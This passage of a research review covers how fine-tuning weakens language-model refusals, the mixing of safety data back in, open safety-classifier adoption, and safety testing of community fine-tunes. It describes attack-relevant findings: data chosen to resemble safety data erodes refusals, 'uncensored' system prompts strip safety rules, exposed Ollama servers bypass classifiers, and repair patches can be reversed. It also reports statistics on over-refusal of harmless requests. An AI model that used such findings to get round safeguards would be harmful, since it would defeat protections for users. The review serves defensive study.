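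A developer who looks only at the average score could also miss a serious decline in one category. Across the fine-tuned models, scores for child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations fell significantly, while the score for malware rose.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiments on open models in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and again found that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone can compromise safety training.

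### Whether similar data does more damage

Hsiung and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals faster when the task data resembles the safety data used to train those refusals. To test this, they compared the model's internal representation of each safety example with its representations of the task examples. They trained one model on the 5,000 most similar safety examples and another on the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned both on the task.

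After training on Alpaca, the 7B model with similar safety data gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the model with dissimilar data. The gap was largest, at just over 10 points, when the 13B model was trained to summarise chat messages. The pattern has exceptions, since models with randomly chosen safety data sometimes did worse than both.

The researchers conclude that companies should keep their safety data confidential, because an attacker could choose fine-tuning data that resembles it. That would be a reason against publishing recipes at all. But smaller developers still have a reason to want the data, because in the experiments the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model trained on all 7,700 safety examples gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time, a lower rate than with any selection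 of 5,000.

The format of fine-tuning data can affect safety as much as its subject. When the same team fine-tuned the fully safety-trained 7B model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, nearly all requests for lists, harmful answers rose from 3.3% to 69.7%. The researchers had picked those examples because they were alike, and a normal dataset would be more varied. But a company that fine-tunes only on short how-to lists would be closer to this case.

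### Mixing safety examples back in

The obvious remedy is to include refusals in the task data. Qi et al. and Hsiung et al. both tried this with the safety examples published by Bianchi et al. SAMSum, in the last row of the table below, is the chat-summarising task.

| Model and task data | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After task data alone | After task data with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
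| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca (Qi and colleagues) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% with 500 examples |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca (Hsiung and colleagues) | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% with 3% safety data |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum (Hsiung and colleagues) | 3.3% | 29.7% | 2.7% with 3% safety data |

Mixing in safety data helped every time but fully repaired the damage only for summarising. A plausible reason is that SAMSum, the summarising dataset, trains one narrow skill, while Alpaca trains the model to obey thousands of varied instructions, which competes directly with learning to refuse. Adding more safety data did not reliably help either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate went back up to 22.1% with 1,000 safety examples instead of 500. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that imitating a few refusals may not restore the same level of safety.

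Hsiung and colleagues also tested a method that puts a secret phrase into the safety examples, so that the model associates the phrase with safe behaviour. The developer then adds the phrase to every conversation. When these examples equalled 1% of the task data, the fully safety-trained model gave harmful answers 3.7% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca, almost as rarely as before. The method suits a team that runs its own chatbot, but offers much less to someone who publishes weights, because people who download the model can leave the phrase out.

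The measured loss of helpfulness was small. Adding 3% safety data to Alpaca raised or lowered the 7B model's MT-Bench score by at most 0.4 points, depending on the model's earlier safety training. The secret-phrase method lowered the fully safety-trained model's score from 5.96 to 5.26, although some other versions improved. On SAMSum, ordinary mixing barely changed the quality of the summaries.

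Neither MT-Bench nor the summarising test would detect over-refusal, because they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model's scores on general tests stayed steady even though it refused innocent questions. These two experiments therefore show that mixing does little harm to general ability, but they don't test whether it causes over-refusal.

### Moving a recipe to another model, language or domain

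The data and the method transfer easily to other models. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns on LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, and the later teams reused their examples on models from two other generations. Within Ai2, the same approach has worked at different model sizes. Ai2 applied the recipe for its 7B model to Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which it announced in December 2025.

The same safety-training recipe can produce different results on different models. Hsiung and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B and 13B the same full set of safety data and then trained both on SAMSum. Afterward, the 7B model gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time and the 13B model 53.3%. A developer who had tested only the smaller model would have greatly underestimated how often the larger one gave harmful answers.

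A developer also has to decide how many safety examples to include in the new training mixture. If the lease-chatbot startup had 5,000 conversations to train on, the 3% rule would mean adding 150 safety examples. The finding that 500 examples are enough would mean adding 500, equal to 10% of its task data. The published experiments don't settle whether the count or the share matters more, so the team would have to try both and measure the refusals.

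A developer can't infer a model's safety in other languages from its English score. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful English requests and on versions of them in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, complying with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. The translations also changed some details of the requests, so language may not account for the whole difference.

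Translating a safety dataset is difficult because a safety-trained language model may refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore replaced the dangerous words with a neutral tag, translated the rest, and filled in the tag afterwards. For example, a sentence about where to buy something can be completed with an illegal drug or with flour, which gives a harmful prompt and a similar harmless one. They expanded 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and report that, outside English, training on the data made models more resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse harmless prompts.

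The labels in the harmless half are less reliable: safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of those they reviewed, compared with 91% of the harmful labels. A developer who trains on the lookalikes without checking them could teach the model to answer some requests it should refuse.

Stronger safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, in any language. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two 8B versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model. The newer one complied with 1.9% of the translated harmful requests, down from 10.1%, but refused 25.1% of the harmless ones, up from 10.2%. Some of the prompts labelled harmless were probably harmful, which would inflate both refusal rates.

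Even within one language, a recipe can fail when requests are phrased differently from its training examples. A model that Bianchi and colleagues trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" was more likely to comply with harmful instructions than one trained on requests like "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". A general dataset is unlikely to match the way a particular product's users write, or to include the harmless questions that matter most for that product. For example, the startup's model should answer a tenant who asks how to break a lease, but it might refuse if its training included too many refusals about burglary.

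The team therefore needs its own tests, which cost far less than the training data. It can run the same few hundred harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, compare the results by category, and add harmless questions in its users' words. Taraghi and colleagues trained each version three times because results vary between runs. A small team may not be able to afford that, but it can at least test the exact model it plans to release.

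## How many application builders use open safety classifiers?

Developers download the main open safety classifiers hundreds of thousands of times a month, but it is much harder to tell how many of them build applications, and how many applications use a classifier to check real people's messages. Download counts, studies of source code, surveys, scans of exposed servers and hosting companies' catalogues support some firm conclusions about availability and interest, but not an adoption rate.

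### Downloads of a classifier and its chat model

On 3 June 2026, Meta's Hugging Face page for its safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B showed 61,673 downloads over the previous month. To interpret that number, we can compare it with downloads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model of the same size and generation. Meta recommends deploying the classifier alongside Llama 3.1. If every developer did so, and each download led to one deployment, the two counts would be about equal.

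They are far apart. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 Models*, a catalogue page from a company that hosts open models, listed both on 14 March 2026, with 6.2 million for the chat model and 45,000 for the classifier:

6,200,000 / 45,000 ≈ 138

Featherless doesn't label its columns, but its figures are very probably monthly downloads, because Hugging Face showed 6.56 million monthly downloads for the chat model in June.

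Two more pairs of counts show the same pattern, although the counts in each pair are 13 days apart. The January 2025 figures come from two Hugging Face collections (lists of models that users save): 5OUNDWAVE5's *llama* for the classifier and ashish-soni08's *Meta AI* for the chat model.

| Dates of the counts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat-model downloads per classifier download |
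|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 18 January 2025 | 114,000 | 5.61 million | 49 |
| 14 March 2026 | 45,000 | 6.2 million | 138 |
| 3 and 16 June 2026 | 61,673 | 6.56 million | 106 |

Meta released a successor to Llama Guard 3 in April 2025, so the table does not show that developers have lost interest in classifiers since that January. The successor, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, is a 12-billion-parameter classifier for text and images. Its download count on 3 June 2026 was 154,991, two and a half times that of Llama Guard 3. Together the two versions had 216,664 downloads, nearly double Llama Guard 3's count in January 2025, which lowers the June ratio to 30 to 1. This ratio overstates classifier use relative to chat models, because some users of Llama Guard 4 run newer chat models that the ratio leaves out.

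The choice of chat model makes an even bigger difference. On the same day in March, Featherless listed 125,000 downloads for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, or 2.8 for each download of Llama Guard 3, compared with 138 for the 8B version. A plausible explanation is that the 8B model runs on cheap hardware, so many people download it for tutorials, experiments and automated tests, which don't need a safety check. The 70B model takes far more memory, and fewer people download it out of curiosity.

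### Which classifiers developers download

Llama Guard competes even with other models built on Llama. On 26 May 2026, Hugging Face listed 74,600 monthly downloads for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, a classifier from the chip company NVIDIA. The same list included a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with its refusals removed, which had 48,000. Help Net Security described Llama Guard 3 as the most widely downloaded content-safety model, which doesn't fit these counts, at least for the 8B version. The description might be true of all versions together, or of downloads since release.

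Newer classifiers can have very few downloads. inclusionAI's *Sing-Guard* collection page lists SingGuard, a family of classifiers released in June 2026 in four sizes, each in two file formats. On 25 August, each of the eight versions had between 116 and 923 downloads.

| Classifier | Monthly downloads | Date in 2026 | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 86M | 4,494,080 | 9 September | Jailbreaks and injected instructions |
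| Llama Guard 4 12B | 154,991 | 3 June | Harmful text and images |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 74,600 | 26 May | Harmful content |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61,673 | 3 June | Harmful text |
| SingGuard, all eight versions | 3,066 | 25 August | Harmful text and images |

The model in the first row, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, needs separate treatment. This small model checks for attempts to manipulate an AI system, such as a message telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions. It doesn't judge whether content is harmful, so it isn't meant to flag a plain request for burglary instructions. Counting it as a content classifier would lower the ratio of 8B chat model downloads to classifier downloads from 106 to about 1.5.

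Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how many developers use a model, as Prompt Guard's history shows. In January 2025, 5OUNDWAVE5's collection showed 9,030 downloads for Prompt Guard. The figure for September 2026 is about 500 times higher. Thousands of new developers may have adopted the model, or a few popular programs may download it automatically every time they start. With 86 million parameters, about 1% as many as Llama Guard 3 8B, it is small enough to download repeatedly.

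### Why a download is not a user

The download count can rise each time a developer's software fetches the files again. Automated tests often run on temporary machines that start empty, so each run may download the model again, and a service that grows from two servers to twenty may download it for each new one. Llama Guard 3's June figure of about 60,000 could have come from that many developers trying it once each, or from 100 teams whose systems each fetched it 20 times a day (100 × 20 × 30 = 60,000). A team that stores its own copy might use the classifier for two years but add to the count only in the month it downloaded it.

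Repeat downloads inflate the chat model's count too, but there is no reason to expect them to inflate both counts by the same factor, so they may distort the ratio. A developer may start fifty copies of the chat model to handle heavy traffic but only two of the classifier, which writes just a few words per check. The download ratio would then be 25 to 1, even though the product checks every message.

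The download count for Llama Guard 3 8B also leaves out many copies of the classifier. Meta publishes the 8-bit version under a separate entry, and Hugging Face links to 15 compressed versions. Such copies can have many downloads. In June, one compressed copy of the 8B chat model had 65,100, slightly more than the main Llama Guard 3 entry.

The largest gap comes from hosted copies. A developer who sends messages to a classifier on Cloudflare's servers downloads nothing from Hugging Face. Suppose 200 startups run Llama 3.1 on rented machines, and 50 of them check their messages with a hosted Llama Guard. All 200 add to Llama 3.1's download count, but the 50 that use Llama Guard add nothing to its count.

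Meta could count people more directly. Before downloading Llama Guard 3, users have to log in to Hugging Face, accept the licence and agree to share their contact information with Meta. Counting the separate accounts that completed this step would exclude most repeat downloads. The count would still include students and researchers, and would leave out everyone who used a hosted copy or a version compressed by someone else.

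### The code of 89 popular applications

Unlike download counts, source code can show whether an application passes its users' messages to a classifier. In *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues examined 89 open-source applications that depend on a language model for their main function. All had more than 1,000 stars, which developers use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included coding assistants, tools for asking questions about documents, and programs that write résumés.

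The researchers used each application's documentation, configuration files and code to record which models it supports, where it runs, how users log in, who can see what, whether it stores conversations and whether people can upload files. They did not record safety filters or moderation, so the study doesn't show how many applications, if any, used safety classifiers.

The study does give a better idea of which applications would need a classifier. ChatGPT was the most widely supported model, in 71 of the 89 applications, followed by Llama in 56. Thirty-five applications could only use models on a provider's servers, where some filtering may already be in place. An open classifier would add most when the model runs locally, which was possible in the other 54 applications. Of those, 38 supported local models through Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware.

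The case for a classifier also depends on how many people use the application. Fifty-two of the applications work only for a single user, who typically installs the program on a personal computer, so a classifier would mostly restrict one adult's use of their own software. The case is stronger for the 37 applications that several people can share, seven of which have public demonstration sites. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found weaknesses in more basic protections, such as two multi-user applications with no access control. The study contains no evidence that developers who skip logins also skip classifiers.

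A follow-up study could fairly easily count how many of the 89 projects use safety classifiers, because the researchers published their data and source code. Searching the projects for the words "llama-guard" would not be enough. The applications support 159 different models between them, and a program that offers many models might list Llama Guard without using it to check anything. Someone would have to confirm that the code sends users' messages to the classifier and acts on the label, and find out whether the check is on by default.

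Even a careful count would miss protections outside the code. A university could install one of these applications and route its traffic through a separate filter, or switch off a built-in protection. The code shows what an application can do, but finding out which protections are in use would require checking each installation. The sample is also limited to popular projects with English documentation, so it excludes small new projects, where a developer working alone is perhaps least likely to have added a classifier.

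### What the AI Alliance's survey can say about startups

Surveys can cover the private products that code studies miss. The AI Alliance's 2024 survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. It also shows how hard it is to learn about small firms from a general survey.

Startups made up 35% of the Alliance's members and enterprises 19%, but enterprises sent about half of the 110 responses. Spisak and colleagues rank academia next, then research organisations and startups in nearly equal numbers, with independent developers and non-profits last. If about 55 responses came from outside enterprises, at most about 18 came from startups, because startups were no more numerous than academics and about as numerous as research organisations.

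A sample of 18 startups is too small to give a useful estimate of the adoption rate. If nine had reported using an open classifier, the true share among similar startups could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%, even with random sampling. The sample also wasn't random, because the startups belonged to an association. Meta and IBM lead that association's trust and safety work and both publish open classifiers, so its members had probably heard more about these tools than a typical startup has.

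At least one respondent to the survey reported using an open classifier. The answers under "other tools" included Granite Guardian, IBM's family of open classifiers, and software that respondents had built themselves. The answers don't show whether Granite Guardian ran in a live product, because the question covered both tools and evaluations, and a company can use Granite Guardian to score a model before launch without using it to check customers' messages.

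Respondents most often used GPT models and Llama. A survey has to separate GPT users from Llama users to be informative, because a startup using OpenAI's API may already have OpenAI's filters.

A more useful survey would report results by number of employees and by how the firm gets its model. It would also include narrower questions than "Do you use guardrails?", because "guardrails" can mean anything from a sentence in the system prompt to a trained classifier. To distinguish deployed classifiers from ones a developer has only tried, it could include questions about whether a classifier checks messages in the product that customers use today, which classifier it is, and whether it can block an answer.

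### Exposed Ollama servers

For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to find computers running Ollama that anyone could reach. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 175,108 such computers in 130 countries.

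Far fewer hosts were running steadily. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Many hosts were on home or telecom networks, others were on large cloud platforms, and a substantial share had no identifiable owner. Some probably belonged to startups or university groups, but the number of hosts is a poor estimate of the number of application builders.

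At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, used standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell the model to drop its safety rules. The true number is higher by an unknown amount, because SentinelLABS could count only the prompts that hosts revealed in their responses.

We also can't learn anything about classifier use from the remaining 174,907 hosts. In a typical product, the user's message goes to the developer's application, which sends it to a classifier and then, if the label is "safe", to Ollama. SentinelLABS and Censys connected directly to Ollama, so a server behind a well-configured classifier looked the same to them as a server with none. If the application uses a hosted classifier, the check happens on another company's machines.

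The scan could have found classifiers running on the same host as the chat model, since Ollama reports which models a machine has. But SentinelLABS ranked models by family, with Llama first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned Llama model, and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, so both would be counted in families made up mostly of chat models. Hosts most often had two or three models installed, enough for a chat model and a classifier. SentinelLABS suggests that operators keep several models for comparison, as backups or for different kinds of work.

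Searching the scan data for individual classifier names would give a minimum number of installed copies, but it would not show whether any application called them.

The exposure is a problem even for developers who installed a classifier, because a stranger who connects directly to the Ollama server bypasses the application and any checks it performs. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as operating outside the guardrails that platform providers apply by default. That fairly describes what a stranger can do with them, but the owners' own products may still have checks.

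### Hosted copies and frameworks

Many developers get their classifiers through an intermediary. Cloudflare and Featherless host Llama Guard 3 8B, and Microsoft includes it in its model catalogue. Together AI hosts Llama Guard 4, which is also available through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one connection to many models (OpenRouter, *Llama Guard 4 12B*). NVIDIA added Llama Guard 4 to the site for NIM, its line of ready-to-run models, within about a month of Meta's release, according to the dates in NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025).

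A catalogue entry shows that developers can use the classifier without renting a graphics processor. Counting how many do would require the hosts' own records. The number of accounts that send regular traffic would be more informative than the total number of messages, because one large customer could send most of them.

Even when a classifier is available, developers may have to write the code that runs it. In Cloudflare's sample code, the developer's program calls Llama Guard by name, and without that call no message reaches the classifier. The same is true of any-guardrail, Mozilla.ai's free package for using different classifiers through the same few commands.

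Meta comes closest to making a safety classifier the default. It describes Llama Guard 3 as "available by default" in its reference implementations for Llama 3.1, which are sample software for building with the model. This does not necessarily mean that the software checks every message unless someone turns the classifier off. Developers who loaded the chat model with other software would not have received the classifier.

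Defaults of this kind could affect adoption far more than another catalogue entry. If a platform had 10,000 small customers, a classifier that was off by default and switched on by 2% of them would cover 200 customers. If it were on by default and 10% turned it off, it would cover 9,000. Some of those 9,000 might not know the classifier was there and would answer "no" if a survey asked whether they used one.

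Intermediaries also influence which version developers use. Mozilla.ai's package supports the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, which Mozilla.ai says it left out because of the image-processing software the newer model requires. Developers who rely on the package will therefore use Llama Guard 3 or a classifier from another family, whatever Meta recommends. This may partly explain why Llama Guard 3 still had tens of thousands of monthly downloads more than a year after Llama Guard 4 came out.

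Frameworks also make it harder to count the developers who use safety classifiers. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers set rules for a chatbot. Spisak and colleagues' examples include avoiding politics, following a planned conversation and keeping to a certain style. A shop could install the toolkit only to stop its assistant from discussing elections. Counting every installation as a deployed safety classifier would therefore overstate the number, but leaving frameworks out would miss developers who use one to run Llama Guard.

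### Named users and research use

Hugging Face links many models to the Spaces that use them, which are small applications hosted on the site. Llama Guard 3 8B had 42 Spaces in June 2026. Judging by their names, five of the eight that Hugging Face displayed first are tools for compressing models, and Llama Guard is probably just one of the models they compress. The other three are a benchmark for guard models, a page of download statistics and a demonstration of DynaGuard from a University of Maryland research group. None of the eight looks like a product that relies on Llama Guard 3 to protect its users.

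Llama Guard 4 had 100 linked Spaces, which may be the most the page will display. Judging by their names, these Spaces seem more like applications. They include a multilingual translator with speech support and a hackathon entry. A small developer working on a translator is close to the kind of user Meta had in mind. But the link doesn't show whether the translator blocks anything the classifier flags, or whether anyone besides its maker uses it.

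A logo on a list of partners or a quotation in a launch announcement shows that a company is interested in a classifier and has perhaps tried it. A startup would give better evidence by describing its own product, naming the classifier and explaining which messages it checks and what happens to those it flags. The share of messages flagged in an ordinary month would be even more convincing, because a company can only report that number if the classifier is running.

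Academic groups use open classifiers heavily as judges in research, which is different from deploying them in an application. They run a model on a set of harmful prompts and have the classifier count the unsafe answers. Hsiung and colleagues measured the effects of fine-tuning this way. Other researchers study the classifiers themselves, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared 18 guard models. The same guard-model benchmark appears among the Spaces of both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4.

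A classifier used as a judge labels answers after an experiment has produced them. It can improve safety indirectly, if a developer uses the results to fix the model, but it doesn't block harmful answers before users see them. A university that publishes papers using Llama Guard as a judge may still run its own chatbot without a classifier.

The surveys and scans don't show how often academic deployers use classifiers in live services. Academics were the second-largest group of respondents to the AI Alliance's survey, and SentinelLABS found academic networks among the Ollama hosts it scanned. But the published findings on universities cover only their interest in safety or their choice of models.

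Download counts can't separate the two uses either, because a research group and a startup could each download the same classifier file just once. A research group that tests 20 models on 300 prompts makes 6,000 checks and may never load the classifier again. The lease startup from the earlier example would make 200,000 checks every month on messages from real tenants.

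## Do developers who fine-tune and republish open models keep them safe?

Most developers who republish a fine-tuned model leave little record of whether they checked its safety. Outsiders can read the model card, look up the listed training data, or download the model and test it against the original. Researchers have tried all three, but nobody has worked out what share of developers keep their models safe.

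### Safety notes on model cards

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted safety notes on the cards of thousands of fine-tunes. They began with four small models that Hugging Face users often fine-tune, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Using data from January 2026, they found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of these models. (An adapter is a small file of trained parameters that works only with the original model.)

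The researchers searched the cards for terms about fine-tuning and safety, such as "lora" and "refusal", and kept the 1,298 that matched. They then used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer four yes-or-no questions about each card: whether it documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intention or measure. They repeated the process for fine-tunes of two larger models.

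| Cards | Four small models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes and adapters found | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Kept after the keyword search | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Task documented | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Method documented | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Dataset documented | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Safety intention or measure documented | 147 | 324 | 12 |

Across all three columns, the judge answered "yes" to the safety question for 483 cards, or 13% of the cards that passed the keyword search and 8% of all the fine-tunes found.

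Han and Takahashi don't report checking the judge's answers about cards against a person's. Even a fairly accurate judge can overcount something rare. Suppose 90 of the 1,298 small-model cards described a safety measure, and the judge identified all of them but also wrongly counted 5% of the rest. Its total would be about 150, close to the reported 147.

A correct "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that the developer made the model safer, either. Han and Takahashi chose 19 fine-tunes for testing, and 11 have a safety note. Five of these were built to refuse less, and two are safety classifiers. The other four are a function-calling model with some safety training, a chat model trained on NVIDIA's content-safety data, a cybersecurity assistant whose card mentions human oversight, and a tool-using model whose card mentions refusal penalties. The researchers chose the 19 for variety, so we can't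 apply these proportions to all 483 cards. But almost certainly fewer than 483 cards describe making a model safer.

Reviews of other kinds of models have found safety information far more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for many types of model. About 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially, while more than 90% described the model's architecture. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models and found safety-specific fields for 75.2%. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists uses the developer forbids.

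These percentages don't show that small developers document safety five times less often than large ones. The most-downloaded models include many from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and the three teams counted different things. One team might count a general warning that a model may produce harmful content, while another might not. Chae and colleagues criticise such warnings because they rarely come with a description of how anyone tested the model or where it failed.

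### What a silent card can mean

A model card that doesn't mention safety could come from a developer who relied on the original model's refusals and had nothing to add, one who tested the fine-tune carefully but never wrote up the results, or one who didn't think about safety at all.

Mamirov and colleagues point out that documentation is mostly voluntary and takes time, and that developers often leave it unchanged when they update a model. Developers also describe the same things in different words, so a keyword search will miss some of what they wrote. The 100 cards and a handful of documents from large AI companies had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage.

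Counting only the usage policies mentioned on model cards can understate how many models have one. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their cards don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models, and including them would have nearly doubled the share with a policy.

Safety notes are also a poor guide to how models behave. In Han and Takahashi's list, Alibaba's own Qwen3 1.7B has no safety note, while Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has one for both its chat and base (raw) versions. On the researchers' tests of harmful requests, where higher scores are safer, Qwen scored 64.0, the Llama chat model 55.8 and the Llama base model about 38.

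### Fine-tunes that list a safety dataset

Developers can list their training datasets in the structured metadata that Hugging Face stores with each model. Anyone could count the models that list BeaverTails, WildJailbreak or another published safety dataset, but no such count seems to be available.

Taraghi and colleagues collected some of the necessary data while studying fine-tuning methods. They retrieved metadata for 834,963 models, kept those trained with small sets of added parameters, and ranked the datasets by how often developers listed them. But they were looking for the five most common datasets, and a safety dataset could have hundreds of users without coming near the top five.

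A count based on listed datasets would miss many developers who use safety data. In Han and Takahashi's review, the judge found a documented dataset on only 1,234 of 3,734 cards (33%). Safety data can also be part of a larger collection, so a developer who used Ai2's Tülu 3 data could train on thousands of refusals and list only the general Tülu dataset.

The count would also include models that aren't safer chatbots. A developer could use the harmful answers in BeaverTails to train a model to refuse, to comply or to classify. DynaGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, both among the 19 fine-tunes, are classifiers. DynaGuard's card mentions both WildGuard and BeaverTails, and Nemotron Safety Guard was trained on published safety data. Developers do reuse open safety data, but some of them use it to build new classifiers.

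### Tests of community fine-tunes against the originals

Han and Takahashi compared the 19 fine-tunes with the original chat models on 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability. Three language models labelled each answer by majority vote. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Original chat model | Models compared with it | Harmful requests: original | Harmful requests: average of fine-tunes | Harmless requests: original | Harmless requests: average of fine-tunes |
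|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 41.1 |

The first row includes Meta's raw Llama 3.2 1B, which isn't a community fine-tune. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1 on harmful requests and from 4.8 points to 0.6 on cyberattack requests.

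The four small Qwen fine-tunes had the opposite problem. All four refused more harmless requests than the original model did, while refusing harmful ones about as often. A developer who tested only with harmful requests would have missed the increase.

Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Vikhr, a Llama fine-tune with no safety note, scored 6.2 points higher than the original on harmful requests. Aegis-SFT-DPO, the chat model trained on NVIDIA's content-safety data, scored 14.2 points lower.

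The developer of Aegis-SFT-DPO probably didn't start from the chat model, so this result is weaker evidence against open safety data than it looks. Han and Takahashi measured how much part of each model's weights differed from the chat version. Aegis-SFT-DPO differed by 18.3%, exactly as much as the raw Llama, while five of the other six Llama 3.2 fine-tunes differed by less than 4%. If the developer started from the raw model, training raised the score by about 3 points.

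Even that small gain may have nothing to do with the safety data. A coding fine-tune with no safety note had also moved 18.3%, and it scored about 14 points above the raw Llama. Aegis-SFT-DPO also gave some strange answers. For example, when the researchers asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied with a question about the next full moon. Its developer seems to have had trouble producing even a basic working chatbot.

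Two function-calling models from the same developer group, Argilla, are a closer comparison. The one with documented safety training lost 1.1 points on harmful requests, and the one with none documented lost 5.7. On cyberattack requests, however, the first lost 4.9 points and the second gained 4.3. We can't tell from one pair with mixed results whether the safety training helped.

The scoring makes small differences hard to trust. Han and Takahashi checked the judges on 275,966 answers and found that all three agreed on only 22.4%. The judges were choosing between two labels, so random guesses would all agree 25% of the time. The majority label matched a separate AI judge's label 79.2% of the time on one set of harmful requests, but only 52.5% of the time on a set of cyberattack requests. The researchers had no human-labelled sample. The majority labelled one answer harmful even though it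 began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist on this topic". The model may have gone on to help after saying this.

The researchers also gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This keeps the comparison fair, but a developer who downloads a fine-tune may use a different prompt or none. The prompt may also help explain why a Llama 3.2 1B fine-tune scored only 1.9 points below the original on harmful requests, even though its maker had deliberately suppressed its refusals. Tests that barely detect a change like this could easily miss accidental damage to a model's safety.

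### Repairing a published fine-tune

People who download a fine-tune often don't have its training data or the money to retrain it, so Han and Takahashi designed a patch that strengthens refusals without further training. They computed the patch from how the original chat model processes harmful and harmless prompts, and saved it as an adapter that works with any fine-tune of that model. For the smallest models, computing the patch took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

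The patch raised the average score on harmful requests for all four families, by 8.5 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 3.5 for Qwen3 1.7B, 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for Qwen3.5 27B. After patching, the Llama 3.2 1B fine-tunes averaged 59.3, higher than the original chat model.

But the models also refused more harmless requests. The average score on those requests fell by about 2 points for the two small families, 4.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.6 for Qwen3.5 27B. The average over all four areas fell for three of the Llama 3.2 1B fine-tunes. The researchers also tried an earlier repair method, RESTA, on the same Llama family. It raised scores on harmful requests by less (5.9 points) but slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests, which might suit a homework helper better.

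The size of these gains depends heavily on the judges. For the Llama 3.2 1B family, the result on harmful requests would have been a gain of 12.1 points with the Qwen judge alone, but a loss of 0.1 points with either the Llama or the Gemma judge alone. Sometimes the label changed but the text hardly did. For example, one model's answer about malware opened with the same words before and after the patch, but the judges labeled the first version as compliance and the second as a refusal.

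Han and Takahashi also built and tested the patch with prompts from the same benchmarks, although they used different prompts for each step. They did not test it against attackers who keep adjusting a prompt until it works. They recommend testing each patched model before a high-stakes release and warn that someone could misuse the patches to weaken refusals. A startup that uses this method should therefore treat it as an experiment and keep its other checks.

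### Models altered to refuse less

Some developers advertise that they have weakened a model's refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for terms associated with safety removal and found 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. These were about 0.4% of the over 2 million models on the site when data collection ended on 9 September 2025.

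The search terms included "roleplay", which could describe a storytelling model whose developer never changed how it refuses requests. Many repositories also hold compressed or repackaged copies of another developer's model. One account had 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. The number of distinct models with weakened safety is therefore probably much smaller than 8,608, although the search would miss models whose developers altered them without advertising it.

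The repositories had about 43.1 million recorded downloads, though this isn't a count of users. For comparison, one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, had 38.4 million. The 20 most-downloaded accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, so a few people's choices determine most of what this audience downloads.

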